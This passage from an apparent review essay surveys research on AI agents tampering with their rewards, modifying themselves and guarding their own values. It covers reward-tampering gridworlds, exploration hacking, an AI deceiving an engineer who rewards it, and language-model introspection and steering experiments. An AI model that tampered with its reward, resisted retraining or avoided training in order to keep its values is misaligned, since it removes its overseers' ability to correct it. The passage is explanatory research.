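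An agent may also be able to falsify its beliefs. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, note that a robot rewarded for believing a room is tidy could write that belief straight into its memory. They also ran simulations in which an agent could step on a blue tile that, depending on the version, raised its reward signal, rewrote its reward function or falsified its observations. The agents had limited computing power and sometimes missed the opportunity, but they tampered consistently when they planned far enough ahead. An agent that has not yet tampered in such a test may therefore just not be planning far enough ahead to do so.

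### An agent that models its own values

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, designed an agent with something close to a self-reflective concept of its own value calculations. At each step, the agent calculates how much discounted utility followed each earlier moment in its history. It then searches for a short program that explains both these totals and its observations, and uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action. Because the program describes the agent as well as the world, the agent can learn facts about itself, such as how much its results improve with more computing power. Researchers can, for example, predict a chess program's playing strength from how many moves ahead it searches.

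Hibbard wants the agent's utility to come from human judgements, which gives the agent a reason to alter the humans. If it always uses the judgements people hold at the time, it learns to keep up with their changing values, but it can also raise its scores by making people easier to please. If it uses the judgements people held on one fixed date, changing people later gains it nothing. But it then has a reason to sabotage any schedule its designers set for updating that date, because it evaluates outcomes only by the judgements it uses now.

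Hibbard proposes that the agent keep up with people's values but give a score of zero to any action that raises their ratings by changing those values. Suppose people would rate an action's results at 0.4 by the values they held before it and at 0.9 by the values they hold afterwards. The change in their values has raised the rating by 0.5, so the agent scores the action 0. The strictest version of the rule forbids any such rise at any later time, while looser versions use the average or the trend.

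The rule would also penalise some harmless influence, such as teaching people to enjoy music they used to dislike. Because it scores past actions, it prevents future manipulation only if the agent generalises correctly from the cases it has seen. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will do so, and suggests that designers estimate the probability instead.

### Tracing the incentive to tamper

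In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out which agents have a reason to tamper. The diagrams show actions, states of the world, reward functions and rewards as points, with arrows from each to whatever it can affect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. Even when such a path exists, the diagram alone can't show that the agent has a reason.

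Everitt and colleagues' main example is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The researchers derive the best behaviour for several agent designs.

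| Design | How it scores the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | With whatever reward function it will have then | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Agent that foresees changes | With its present function, knowing that its later self will follow the changed one | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Agent that ignores changes | With its present function, as if it would always follow that function | Leaves the tiles alone, accepts the user's correction, and collects diamonds |
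| Agent that learns the intended function | With its best estimate of what the user wants | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The agent that foresees changes is the same as the realistic agent, and the agent that ignores them reasons like the ignorant agent. An agent that is indifferent to losing its present goals could damage itself, but this indifference also allows the user to correct it.

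The better choice depends on how much the designers trust the reward function they wrote. If the function is right, an agent that foresees changes to it will protect it from accidents. If it may be wrong, the designers need an agent that does not resist correction. Such an agent can waste effort because it does not prepare for a new goal. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

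These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other agents could inspect the function, even an agent that ignored how the function affects its later choices might alter it, for example to convince them that it would cooperate. The agent that learns the intended function has a different weakness, because it seeks information about what the user wants and might interrogate the user by force to get it.

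### Whisky and gold

The models so far mostly assume that an agent knows what a change would do to it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues built a test for learning agents that have to find this out. An agent in a small grid gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the round, and 5 points if it drinks a flask of whisky on the way. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9. Most of its moves then become random and it takes much longer to reach the gold, so it should walk around the flask.

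Sarsa, a standard algorithm, learned to allow for the effect of the whisky, but Q-learning, another standard algorithm, did not. Q-learning bases its estimate of an action's value on the best possible next action, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes. Suppose a drunken agent needs 40 extra steps to reach the gold and γ is 0.99. Ignoring a sober agent's short walk, the gold alone is worth 50. Q-learning values the whisky and gold together at 5 + 50 = 55, because its estimate is based on the agent walking straight to the gold after drinking. Sarsa's estimate includes the delay caused by staggering, so it is 5 + 0.99⁴⁰ × 50, or about 38.

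Leike and colleagues thought Sarsa coped because it is an "on-policy" method, which evaluates the policy the agent is following, whereas Q-learning evaluates the best policy it could follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation is incomplete. They proved that a version of Sarsa that learns from the next action the agent intended, before the whisky interfered, also ends up ignoring the whisky, as Q-learning does. So the crucial difference is whether an algorithm learns from intended or executed actions.

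Their result also applies to a supervisor who overrides an agent's actions. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions will not detect the damage it does to itself, but it also will not learn to hide from the supervisor. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to its reward function, and that some versions of Sarsa may anticipate them.

The test is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes its tasks, including whisky and gold, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language-model agents read only that the flask is an "item" worth 5 points, and must learn from experience that it scrambles their actions.

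### Small errors that grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always picks the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent may pick an option whose expected value is up to ε below the best. The agent discounts a loss t steps from now by a factor of γᵗ, so it can accept a change that will lose it ε/γᵗ by then. This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches the most the agent can lose.

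With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the most the agent can lose is 10, the value of a perfect future.

| Steps from now | Worst possible loss from that point on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 0.1 |
| 44 | 1 |
| 66 | 10 |

An equally careless agent that could not modify itself would never fall more than 0.01 short. Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.5, the self-modifying agent could lose everything within eight steps. Making an agent short-sighted to weaken its motive for seizing power would also make it more careless about how it changes itself.

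Mistaken knowledge does less harm. If an agent always makes the best choice by its own utility function, but that function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, then with γ = 0.9 it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. This limit does not grow with time. The agent has no reason, by its own slightly wrong values, to make those values worse. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor.

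The exponential loss is a worst case, and an agent with random errors would not necessarily choose the most damaging changes. The model also leaves out people who might notice the decline and repair the agent. Still, the model shows that an agent can start out nearly rational with almost no guarantee about what it will become.

### Agents that are still learning what to value

Realistic agents already know their utility function, but many designers would prefer an agent that learns what people want. For such an agent, scoring the future with its present values can give the wrong answer. *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to someone whose location it doesn't know but can find out for a small penalty.

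Suppose the customer is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the garden, a correct delivery has a utility of 1, and asking where the customer is reduces utility by 0.1. The drone's present utility function assigns 0.5 to a delivery to either place. If the drone used this function to judge the delivery it would make after asking, it would get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and decide not to ask. To recognize that asking is worthwhile, it must use the values it will have once it knows the answer, which give 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

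This resembles hedonistic reasoning, since the drone scores the future with values it does not yet have. But the drone's future values depend on evidence about the customer, whereas a hedonistic agent picks whichever values are easiest to satisfy. Dewey handles such cases by having the agent weight several possible utility functions by their probability given the evidence. The drone then treats the right utility function as a fact to discover and cannot gain by choosing a convenient one. But evidence has to reach an agent through some physical channel, and an agent that can tamper with the channel faces the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues describe.

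### The limits of foresight

A realistic agent must also predict how it would behave after any change it considers, but no algorithm can do this for all programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem, a result about what computers cannot decide, to prove that no general method can determine whether a property of a self-modifying agent's behaviour, such as always finishing its calculations, will survive the agent's next change to itself.

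Self-modifying agents need not be unsafe, since an agent could restrict itself to changes it can check. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will help according to its current utility function. It must therefore reject every improvement it cannot prove.

Designers could instead put an outside check, such as a set of tests, between an agent and its next version. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models this check as a program that must approve or reject each update. The paper constructs updates that work against the check, using a theorem about programs that can refer to their own code. For example, an update might run the check on itself and then do the opposite of what the check predicted.

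An edit that brings a provable gain can also leave an agent worse off. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that edit themselves whenever they can prove an immediate gain in utility on the evidence they have. Such an edit can make the agent so flexible that it no longer meets the statistical conditions for learning reliably. For example, a cleaning robot might replace a simple rule about where litter collects with one flexible enough to match the last ten evenings perfectly. Its score on those evenings would rise, but because the new rule could have matched any ten evenings, the robot would have little reason to trust the rule's forecast for the eleventh. A realistic agent would refuse the edit if it foresaw this problem, but foreseeing it requires judging how well it will learn from evidence it has not yet seen.

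## Preferences about one's own preferences

The agents in these formal models never object to their own goals, but people often do. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish he did not want one. This wish is a higher-order preference, a preference about one's own preferences.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that having preferences about one's own preferences is essential to being a person. Animals have desires, and a creature might even reason well about how to satisfy them, but a person also cares which desires they act on. Frankfurt imagined three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always struggles against it in vain. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers whether he wants to have the craving. All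 three take the drug, so their higher-order preferences can't be inferred from their drug use. But if they were offered a medicine that ended the craving, the unwilling addict would take it and the willing addict would refuse.

Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt thinks a person must have preferences about which desires move them to act, and the doctor's wish to feel the craving is not one of these.

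Heyman (2017) proposes that real addicts who don't want to desire drugs, and who manage to stop craving them, pass Frankfurt's test for free will. Dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years, so many addicts do stop, unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But some may stop because of the cost or the law, without ever having had an opinion about their craving.

### An AI meant to obey the law

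Higher-order preferences matter more in an agent that can rewrite itself, because it can act on them directly. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes considers an AI whose designers want it to obey the law, and asks whether it values obeying the law and whether it values having that value. He discusses the two cases in which the answers differ, and the same reasoning applies to the two in which they match.

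| Does it value obeying the law? | How does it feel about valuing this? | What it is moved to do | What the designer would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Likes it | Keep the value | The same |
| Yes | Dislikes it | Get rid of the value | To prevent the change |
| No | Would like to value it | Acquire the value | To let the change happen |
| No | Would dislike valuing it | Stay as it is | To change the AI, which will not help |

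The table describes likes and dislikes because an AI that valued obeying the law, but was indifferent to having that value, would have no reason to change it.

An AI that dislikes having one of its values has some motive to change it, but its other values may outweigh that motive. For example, it might value a year of obeying the law at 10 and a year of caring about the law at −4. If it expects to break the law constantly once it stops caring, it would gain 4 and lose 10 by dropping the value, so it keeps it. If it expects the police to make it obey anyway, it gains 4 and loses nothing, so it drops the value. Such an AI is most likely to discard its respect for the law when it expects to behave the same way without it.

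The AI might make the change by hacking into itself. Byrnes thinks that even if its code were perfectly secure, the AI could probably still steer credit assignment by choosing what to think about. For example, it might think about a clever tax dodge whenever it expected praise, so that tax dodging got the credit.

An agent can also have preferences about its second-order preferences, and so on. Byrnes notes that an AI could in principle hate the fact that it values the fact that it hates valuing the law. Frankfurt also saw no theoretical limit to the number of levels, but he thought that someone who commits to a desire without reservation has settled whether they want it at every level.

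### Why the levels usually agree

Byrnes expects conflicts between levels of preference to be rare in an agent that gets its higher-order preferences only by reasoning from ends to means. Suppose an AI wants to obey the law but has no preference yet about having that desire. The most obvious consequence of the desire is that the AI will obey the law, which it already values. The AI therefore comes to value the desire as a means, much as queueing at the bakery gained value from the cake. It now wants to want to obey the law, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level.

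The same reasoning applies to bad values. An AI that wants to break the law will come to approve of wanting to break it, which puts it in the last row of the table.

However, a desire can have effects besides the actions it motivates, and these can make an agent's preferences about its desires conflict with the desires themselves. Byrnes describes two such effects in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). First, other agents may be able to read the agent's mind and respond to what it wants. For instance, an AI whose designers inspect its motives has a reason to want motives that will pass inspection, whatever those motives lead to. Second, the agent's reward function may respond to its thoughts as well as its actions. Byrnes thinks this second effect is the main reason people so often disapprove of their own desires.

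### Pride and shame

People commonly want candy without wanting to want it, or dislike homework but wish they liked it. Byrnes attributes most such conflicts to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. When two friends are together and paying attention to each other, each feels good when the other is pleased and bad when the other is displeased. The response then spreads to situations where a person only imagines what an absent friend would think. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he gives the example of people who take pride in their honesty. Thinking of themselves as honest gives them an immediate burst of pleasure, which he regards as a reward in its own right.

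According to Byrnes, the desires that people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds. Other people can't read a person's mind very well, but the person's own reward function has access to their thoughts. The rest of the reward function produces what people call urges, such as the desire for candy. Byrnes thinks that urges and endorsed desires both come from the reward function, although many people feel that urges come from human nature and endorsed desires come from reason.

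If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following rules, Byrnes expects the robot to want her to notice, and to be willing to deceive her. He does not expect it to take pride in following the rules, because the reward depends only on what she sees.

One reader of the essay on human intuitions reports deliberately changing whose approval they imagined, from a vague imaginary judge to a type of fictional character they had chosen. They soon felt proud of selfish acts that would never have made them proud before, and they stopped reacting much to the deaths of people they loved. This is an example of a person changing an internal setting by thought, but it is a single anonymous account, and other things in the reader's life may have caused the change.

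Pride cannot be the whole explanation, and Byrnes accepts that higher-order preferences have other sources. A smoker may want a long life every morning and still light a cigarette every evening. In the morning, he has a reason to wish his craving gone even if nobody's opinion matters to him, because it gets in the way of living longer. Approval Reward is also a very flexible idea. Byrnes uses it to explain why someone saves for a car, arguing that saving brings immediate pride. If imagined approval can explain almost any patient or principled act, few observations could count against the theory.

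Sociopaths might offer a test, because Byrnes thinks their Approval Reward is very weak. They should therefore have fewer conflicts of this kind than other people, or different ones. When a reader asked how sociopaths reflect on their desires, Byrnes said he didn't know. In 2026 he added that a podcast on a related subject made sense in his model.

An AI without anything like pride could still have several desires that compete for its time, and it might consider deleting one to free time for the others. Byrnes tentatively expects it to keep them all, at least if each extra bit of success at one aim is worth less than the last. Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between cleaning and gardening, and values a plan at ln(cleaning hours) + ln(gardening hours), where ln is the natural logarithm. This value is highest at five hours each and falls without limit as gardening hours approach zero,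 so by its current values the robot would do worse if it deleted its desire to garden and spent all its time cleaning.

| Cleaning hours | Gardening hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | About 0 |

The value falls without limit as the hours spent gardening approach zero. The robot uses all its present values, including its love of gardening, to decide whether to delete that love, so it refuses.

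### Protecting the values one has

Means-end reasoning also gives an agent a motive to keep its values, as realistic agents do in the formal models. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. He refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he foresees that taking it would lead him to kill them.

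Byrnes gives a more everyday example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). A man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war is partway through a years-long disarmament project. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug, or a meditation workshop, that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because it would lead him to abandon the project. He might refuse even if he believed that the bliss would be real and that he would later be glad he had accepted.

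The motive to shape one's own preferences depends on caring about the future. Someone who only wants to enjoy the song now playing has no reason to care what they will want tomorrow. Byrnes expects any AI capable enough to be called an AGI to have goals for the distant future, because without them it would get little done.

Byrnes sees no reason why an agent would grow used to changes in its reward function, even if its designers had changed it often. Whatever the agent's history, it has some desires at any given moment, and if they concern the future, it has a reason to keep them.

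But he calls this a very strong default rather than a certainty, because an agent can have other desires that favour change. He points to people as proof that this happens. They speak of brainwashing, and radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, but people also look back on decades of change and feel they have grown wiser. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes how freely human preferences change. People learn to like exotic foods, switch political sides, and go from hating drugs to using them and back again. The chapter argues that this happens because anything that predicts reward can become rewarding itself. For example, a Christian may help the poor in order to reach heaven, lose his faith, and still want to help the poor.

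Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why people welcome change in themselves. If someone's friends and idols admire people who grow, they will want to grow too. But approval can also make people cling to their values, because wanting to impress someone next year is a goal for the future.

Age is weaker evidence than it seems, as Byrnes partly concedes. People cannot avoid changing as they get older, and they may accept the changes only for that reason. When Riis and colleagues asked young people about imaginary pills, which they could refuse, most were reluctant to change the traits they considered fundamental to who they were. An AI that could edit itself would also be able to refuse a change.

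The clearest exception would be an AI that wanted people to remain able to correct it. If its designers managed to give it that wish, it would have a reason to accept changes to its other values.

### Avoiding experiences that change desires

People cannot simply switch off the process that changes their desires, but they can avoid the experiences that trigger it. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying new actions and getting into new situations. An agent deliberately leaves its exploration incomplete when it avoids an experience because it predicts that the experience would be rewarding and would therefore change what it wants.

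An agent that deliberately avoids some experiences to preserve its current desires needs self-reflective concepts. It has to know that rewards change its desires and predict which experiences would do so. A mouse that has never found a lever that delivers rewards has also missed an experience that could change its desires, but not deliberately.

Deliberate incomplete exploration can preserve good values or bad ones. Consider two AI assistants that receive reward when users rate them highly. One likes giving honest answers. It predicts that flattering users would earn high ratings and that it would come to enjoy doing so, so it never flatters them. The other already likes flattery, and its designers have begun new training that rewards blunt honesty. It predicts that a few honest answers would change its tastes, so it never gives one. The designers would be grateful to the first assistant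 and alarmed by the second, although both reason in the same way and each would consider its own choice good.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar. Byrnes thinks the name is misleadingly negative, since the behaviour can protect values that the designers want. It could even protect an AI from a badly written reward function. For example, if the function rewards the AI for praise from people, further learning might teach it to get praise by threatening them. An AI that avoided such learning would stay closer to what its designers intended.

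An agent can try to preserve its desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, but it can misjudge which experiences those are. An AI with access to its own code could preserve its desires more reliably by setting their learning rate to zero while it continues to learn about the world.

In Byrnes's design, an AI's values start out random and become useful only because training keeps changing them. If the AI learns to protect its values before training has made them good, it will protect bad ones.

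### Revising oneself by one's own standards

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI with current methods would be catastrophic, argue that an AI would use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future, so one that started with alien preferences would very likely end up with alien preferences. They make this argument in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, in response to some people's hope that a very intelligent AI would correct its own bad values once it understood that they differed from what its creators had intended.

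Like Turner, they draw an analogy with evolution. People now understand that evolution selected them for passing on their genes, but they don't change their goals to match. They would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. When they try to become better people, they use their own sense of what is good, which evolved but is not directed at spreading genes.

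Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish mistaken beliefs from strange goals. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments has a reason to fix the fault, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change its goal, because when it reflects on this desire, it sees that the desire leads to the giant cheesecakes it wants.

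Reflection could also remove good traits that designers had instilled. People value curiosity for its own sake, but it also serves as a rough guide to which information is worth seeking. An AI that could calculate the value of information directly, and had no fondness for its own curiosity, might delete that curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness could disappear at this stage too. They add that small accidents may have large effects, and mention people who trace their adult outlook to a single thought they had at about age six.

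The evolution analogy is limited because evolution had no way to explain a goal to early humans or check whether they had adopted it, while designers can inspect an AI and retrain it. But inspection and retraining help only while the AI accepts correction, and they do not show that the AI would correct itself.

A better reply is that an AI's own standards might include a wish to do what people would endorse. The argument from current preferences would then work in the designers' favour, since the AI would protect this wish and revise its other values to fit it. Byrnes cites essays by Alex Turner and Thane Ruthenis as examples of the hopeful view that an AI with good early values could keep them from being corrupted. So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument establishes that an AI will not drift towards human values just because it is intelligent. They are also pessimistic about designers giving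 it good standards at the start, but that is a separate question.

People's values sometimes improve through reflection. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that someone may start out indifferent to slavery, because its victims belong to another group, and later come to care. They attribute this to the messy way human minds revise values, which they think another kind of mind would be unlikely to share.

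In Byrnes's account of reflection, people's endorsed desires can lead them to plan against their urges and change their behaviour greatly. He expects the same in an AI with something like Approval Reward, perhaps to a greater degree because it could edit itself more easily. Without such a reward, he expects reflection to change an AI's desires very little and mainly make the AI better at satisfying them. Such an AI would change less than one in which small accidents compound, but that is no more reassuring if its desires are bad. Designers also do not know how to write a human-like conscience in code, which Byrnes calls an unsolved problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026).

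### Raising reward and guarding values

An agent that guards its values may seem to be the opposite of one that wireheads. Herd and colleagues compare the two by imagining a device that would put someone in permanent ecstasy with none of the drawbacks of a drug, switching off each day for long enough to let the user eat and wash. Someone who judged the offer by their current goals would refuse, as a realistic agent would, while someone who wanted the most total future reward would accept.

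Herd and colleagues doubt that human planners are safe from such offers. Because of past pleasures, a person already places some value on the idea of a new one, as with a first dose of a drug, so they can choose the device based on their present values.

The two motives also overlap, because wanting reward is a desire an agent may want to protect. Byrnes points out that an agent guards its desires, not its reward function. An agent that wants a high reward signal would try to keep that desire while rewriting the function to return an infinite reward. The table compares this agent with a cleaning robot that cares only about clean floors. Both agents plan for the long term and expect the edits to work as described.

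| Possible edit | Agent that wants reward | Robot that wants clean floors |
|---|---|---|
| Set the reward signal permanently to its maximum | Makes the edit | Refuses, because the surprising reward could change what it wants |
| Delete the desire for clean floors | Makes the edit if cleaning gets in the way of reward | Refuses |
| Delete the desire for reward | Refuses | Has no such desire to delete |
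| Stop rewards from changing its desires | Makes the edit, to go on wanting reward | Makes the edit, to go on wanting clean floors |

The last edit would look the same from outside in both agents. A designer who found that an AI had switched off the updating of its desires would know that the AI was protecting something, but would need other evidence to tell whether it was protecting reward, clean floors or respect for the law.

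## Whether language models can sense and change their own internal states

Language models let researchers test some of these ideas on a real artificial agent. Researchers can read a model's activations, the temporary numbers inside it, and alter them while it runs. This lets them put a model into a known internal state and test whether it detects the state and whether it acts to end or restore it.

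### Activation steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each token in a series of layers. After each layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers. In activation steering, a researcher aims to shift the model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern, called a steering vector, to these numbers.

Steering vectors are easy to make. The programmer Simon Willison describes running a model on contrasting prompts, such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", and computing the pattern that separates the two sets of activations. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

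steering vector = average activation for happy text − average activation for sad text

new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for happy text and (1, 1) for sad text. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, 0). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 would turn an activation of (2, 5) into (3, 5), and a strength of −0.5 would turn it into (1, 5). Real activations contain thousands of numbers. If the strength is too high, the model writes nonsense.

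The vector captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of text, including differences the researcher did not intend. If all the happy examples mention sunshine, part of the vector may represent sunshine. Adding any large vector can also disturb a model, so careful experiments include random vectors of the same size for comparison.

### Noticing an injected concept

A model that says it feels strange may only be repeating the kind of thing people write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore injected known concepts into the activations of models made by his employer, Anthropic, and compared the models' reports with what he had injected. The models sometimes noticed an injection and named the concept correctly, and the strongest model did so in about 20 per cent of trials.

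A model might correctly name an injected concept without noticing the injection, because steering it towards the concept of bread also makes it more likely to say "bread". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, examined this problem in two large open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. They told each model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. They injected 821 concepts at many layers.

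At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent replies and Llama in 32 per cent. Neither model reported one in the 80 trials without an injection, but both named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses, whatever concept the researchers had injected, and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

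If the models could partly sense the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for an injection of "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify it. They also found that making a model output the injected word earlier in the conversation helped it name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection, so the two abilities seem to depend on different processes.

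Steering can also make a model say yes to absurd questions. With strong steering at one of the best layers, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials that it could feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so a tendency to agree does not explain all its reports. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had, so its reports about itself at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

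The models may also detect more than they report. In trials where they denied noticing anything, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers suppressed the signal. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when a model was speaking in its trained role as an assistant. They attribute the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

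An agent that detects only a disturbance has a very limited self-reflective concept. It is like a driver who hears a strange engine noise but cannot tell which part is failing. He can stop the car or take it to a garage, but cannot plan to replace the part. Similarly, a model might ask for a reset without knowing which of its internal settings had changed.

Models seem to have more specific information about some of their other states. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models conflicting information, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. They measured how strongly each answer appeared in a model's activations, showed the model examples of these scores, and asked it to predict new ones. The models often did well above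 chance, and their predictions shifted when the researchers strengthened one of the answers in the activations. This suggests that models have some access to the strength of their beliefs, but it does not show that they have feelings about those beliefs or want to change them.

### Changing activations on request

An agent may notice a state without being able to control it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback to test whether models can control their internal states. People in brain scanners have used neurofeedback to raise activity in their reward regions. The researchers gave models sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to how strongly it activated a particular direction in the model's activation space.

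After seeing up to 256 examples, a model had to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would produce a given label, or shift its activations towards a label while processing a sentence that the researchers had chosen. Models could do all of these to some extent, but they had much less control when they could not choose the words. They did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse with directions that had no clear meaning or that accounted for little of the variation in their activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their internal activity.

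Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could succeed without sensing its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 mostly describe kind acts, the model can write about another kind act, and its activations will change to match. Even when the researchers choose the sentence, the model may be preparing to write something kind. An outsider who read the same examples could work out what to do.

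The researchers therefore designed a test in which the conversation does not reveal the target. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and maximise a score from 0 to 100 that it received after each repetition. The score depended on the model's activations, for instance on how positive they made the sentence appear, but the researchers did not tell the model this. They rewarded a shift in one direction in the first condition and in the opposite direction in the second, and gave random scores in the third.

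The researchers tested 120 combinations of four models, three kinds of sentence, five layers and two measures. Rewarding opposite directions produced a significant difference of the expected kind in 45 of them.

| Group of tests | Significant results |
|---|---|
| Positive and negative sentences | 24 of 40 |
| True and false sentences | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small model | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family | 6 of 30 |

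The groups overlap because each model saw every kind of sentence. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce so many significant results, but all the effects were small. For positive and negative sentences at the middle layer, activations became more positive even when the scores were random or rewarded negativity, so something other than the feedback caused much of the change. Aoki and colleagues conclude that superficial mechanisms could explain the earlier positive results. They add that failing their test does not prove that a model lacks control. The test was hard because the models had to discover the target from 50 numbers and could not reason in writing between attempts.

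Indirect control is still a form of control. Byrnes can produce tears by thinking about shivering kittens, although he cannot sense or adjust the neurons responsible. A model that writes kind sentences to make its activations more "moral" also controls them indirectly. Aoki and colleagues describe another of Lindsey's experiments, in which models wrote a fixed sentence while instructed to think about an unrelated word, and their activations shifted towards that word. These models can change an internal state on request, but the instruction tells them what to change. Even success in the stricter test would not require a self-reflective concept, since a model could find by chance something that raised the score and repeat it, as a mouse learns to press a lever.

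### Places that acquired a feeling

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether models act on internal states that are good or bad, a property psychologists call valence. They made a steering vector from short first-person passages. The positive passages described contentment, relief, serenity or absorption in a task, and the negative ones described distress, frustration, weariness or dread. They also removed patterns common in neutral text so that the vector would mostly capture the difference between good and bad.

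In each conversation, the model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. It wrote a few sentences about its experience on every visit. The researchers steered it during its visits to one zone but not the other. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in.

Models tended to choose a zone where they had received positive steering and avoid one where they had received negative steering. The text they had written could alone explain this. Under negative steering, one model described crushing silence and menacing shadows, and anyone who read that description might prefer the other zone.

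The second experiment used the model's cache to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the steering itself. As a model reads a conversation, it stores some of its calculations for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. Steering can therefore change the cache even when the text is identical. The model first wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then had it process the finished text again, steering it only during the passages about one zone, and asked it to choose.

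They measured its preference as

preference = ln(probability of the steered zone) − ln(probability of the other zone)

In one example, the preference for one zone was 1.78 without steering, meaning the model was about 6 times as likely to name that zone as the other. Positive steering while the cache was being built raised the preference to 3.53, or about 34 times as likely. The model would probably have chosen the same zone without steering, but the hidden state strengthened its preference even though every visible word was the same.

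The effect grew with steering strength, and random vectors had much smaller effects. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, which suggests that steering did more than make one zone's name easier to say. Most models could still repeat what they had written about the zones, so steering had not simply damaged their memory of the text. Berg and Kaiser found a clear effect in five of the seven models. In Qwen3-32B it appeared only when they asked which zone to avoid, and in Gemma-3-27B it weakened at the highest strengths.

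### Whose feeling it was

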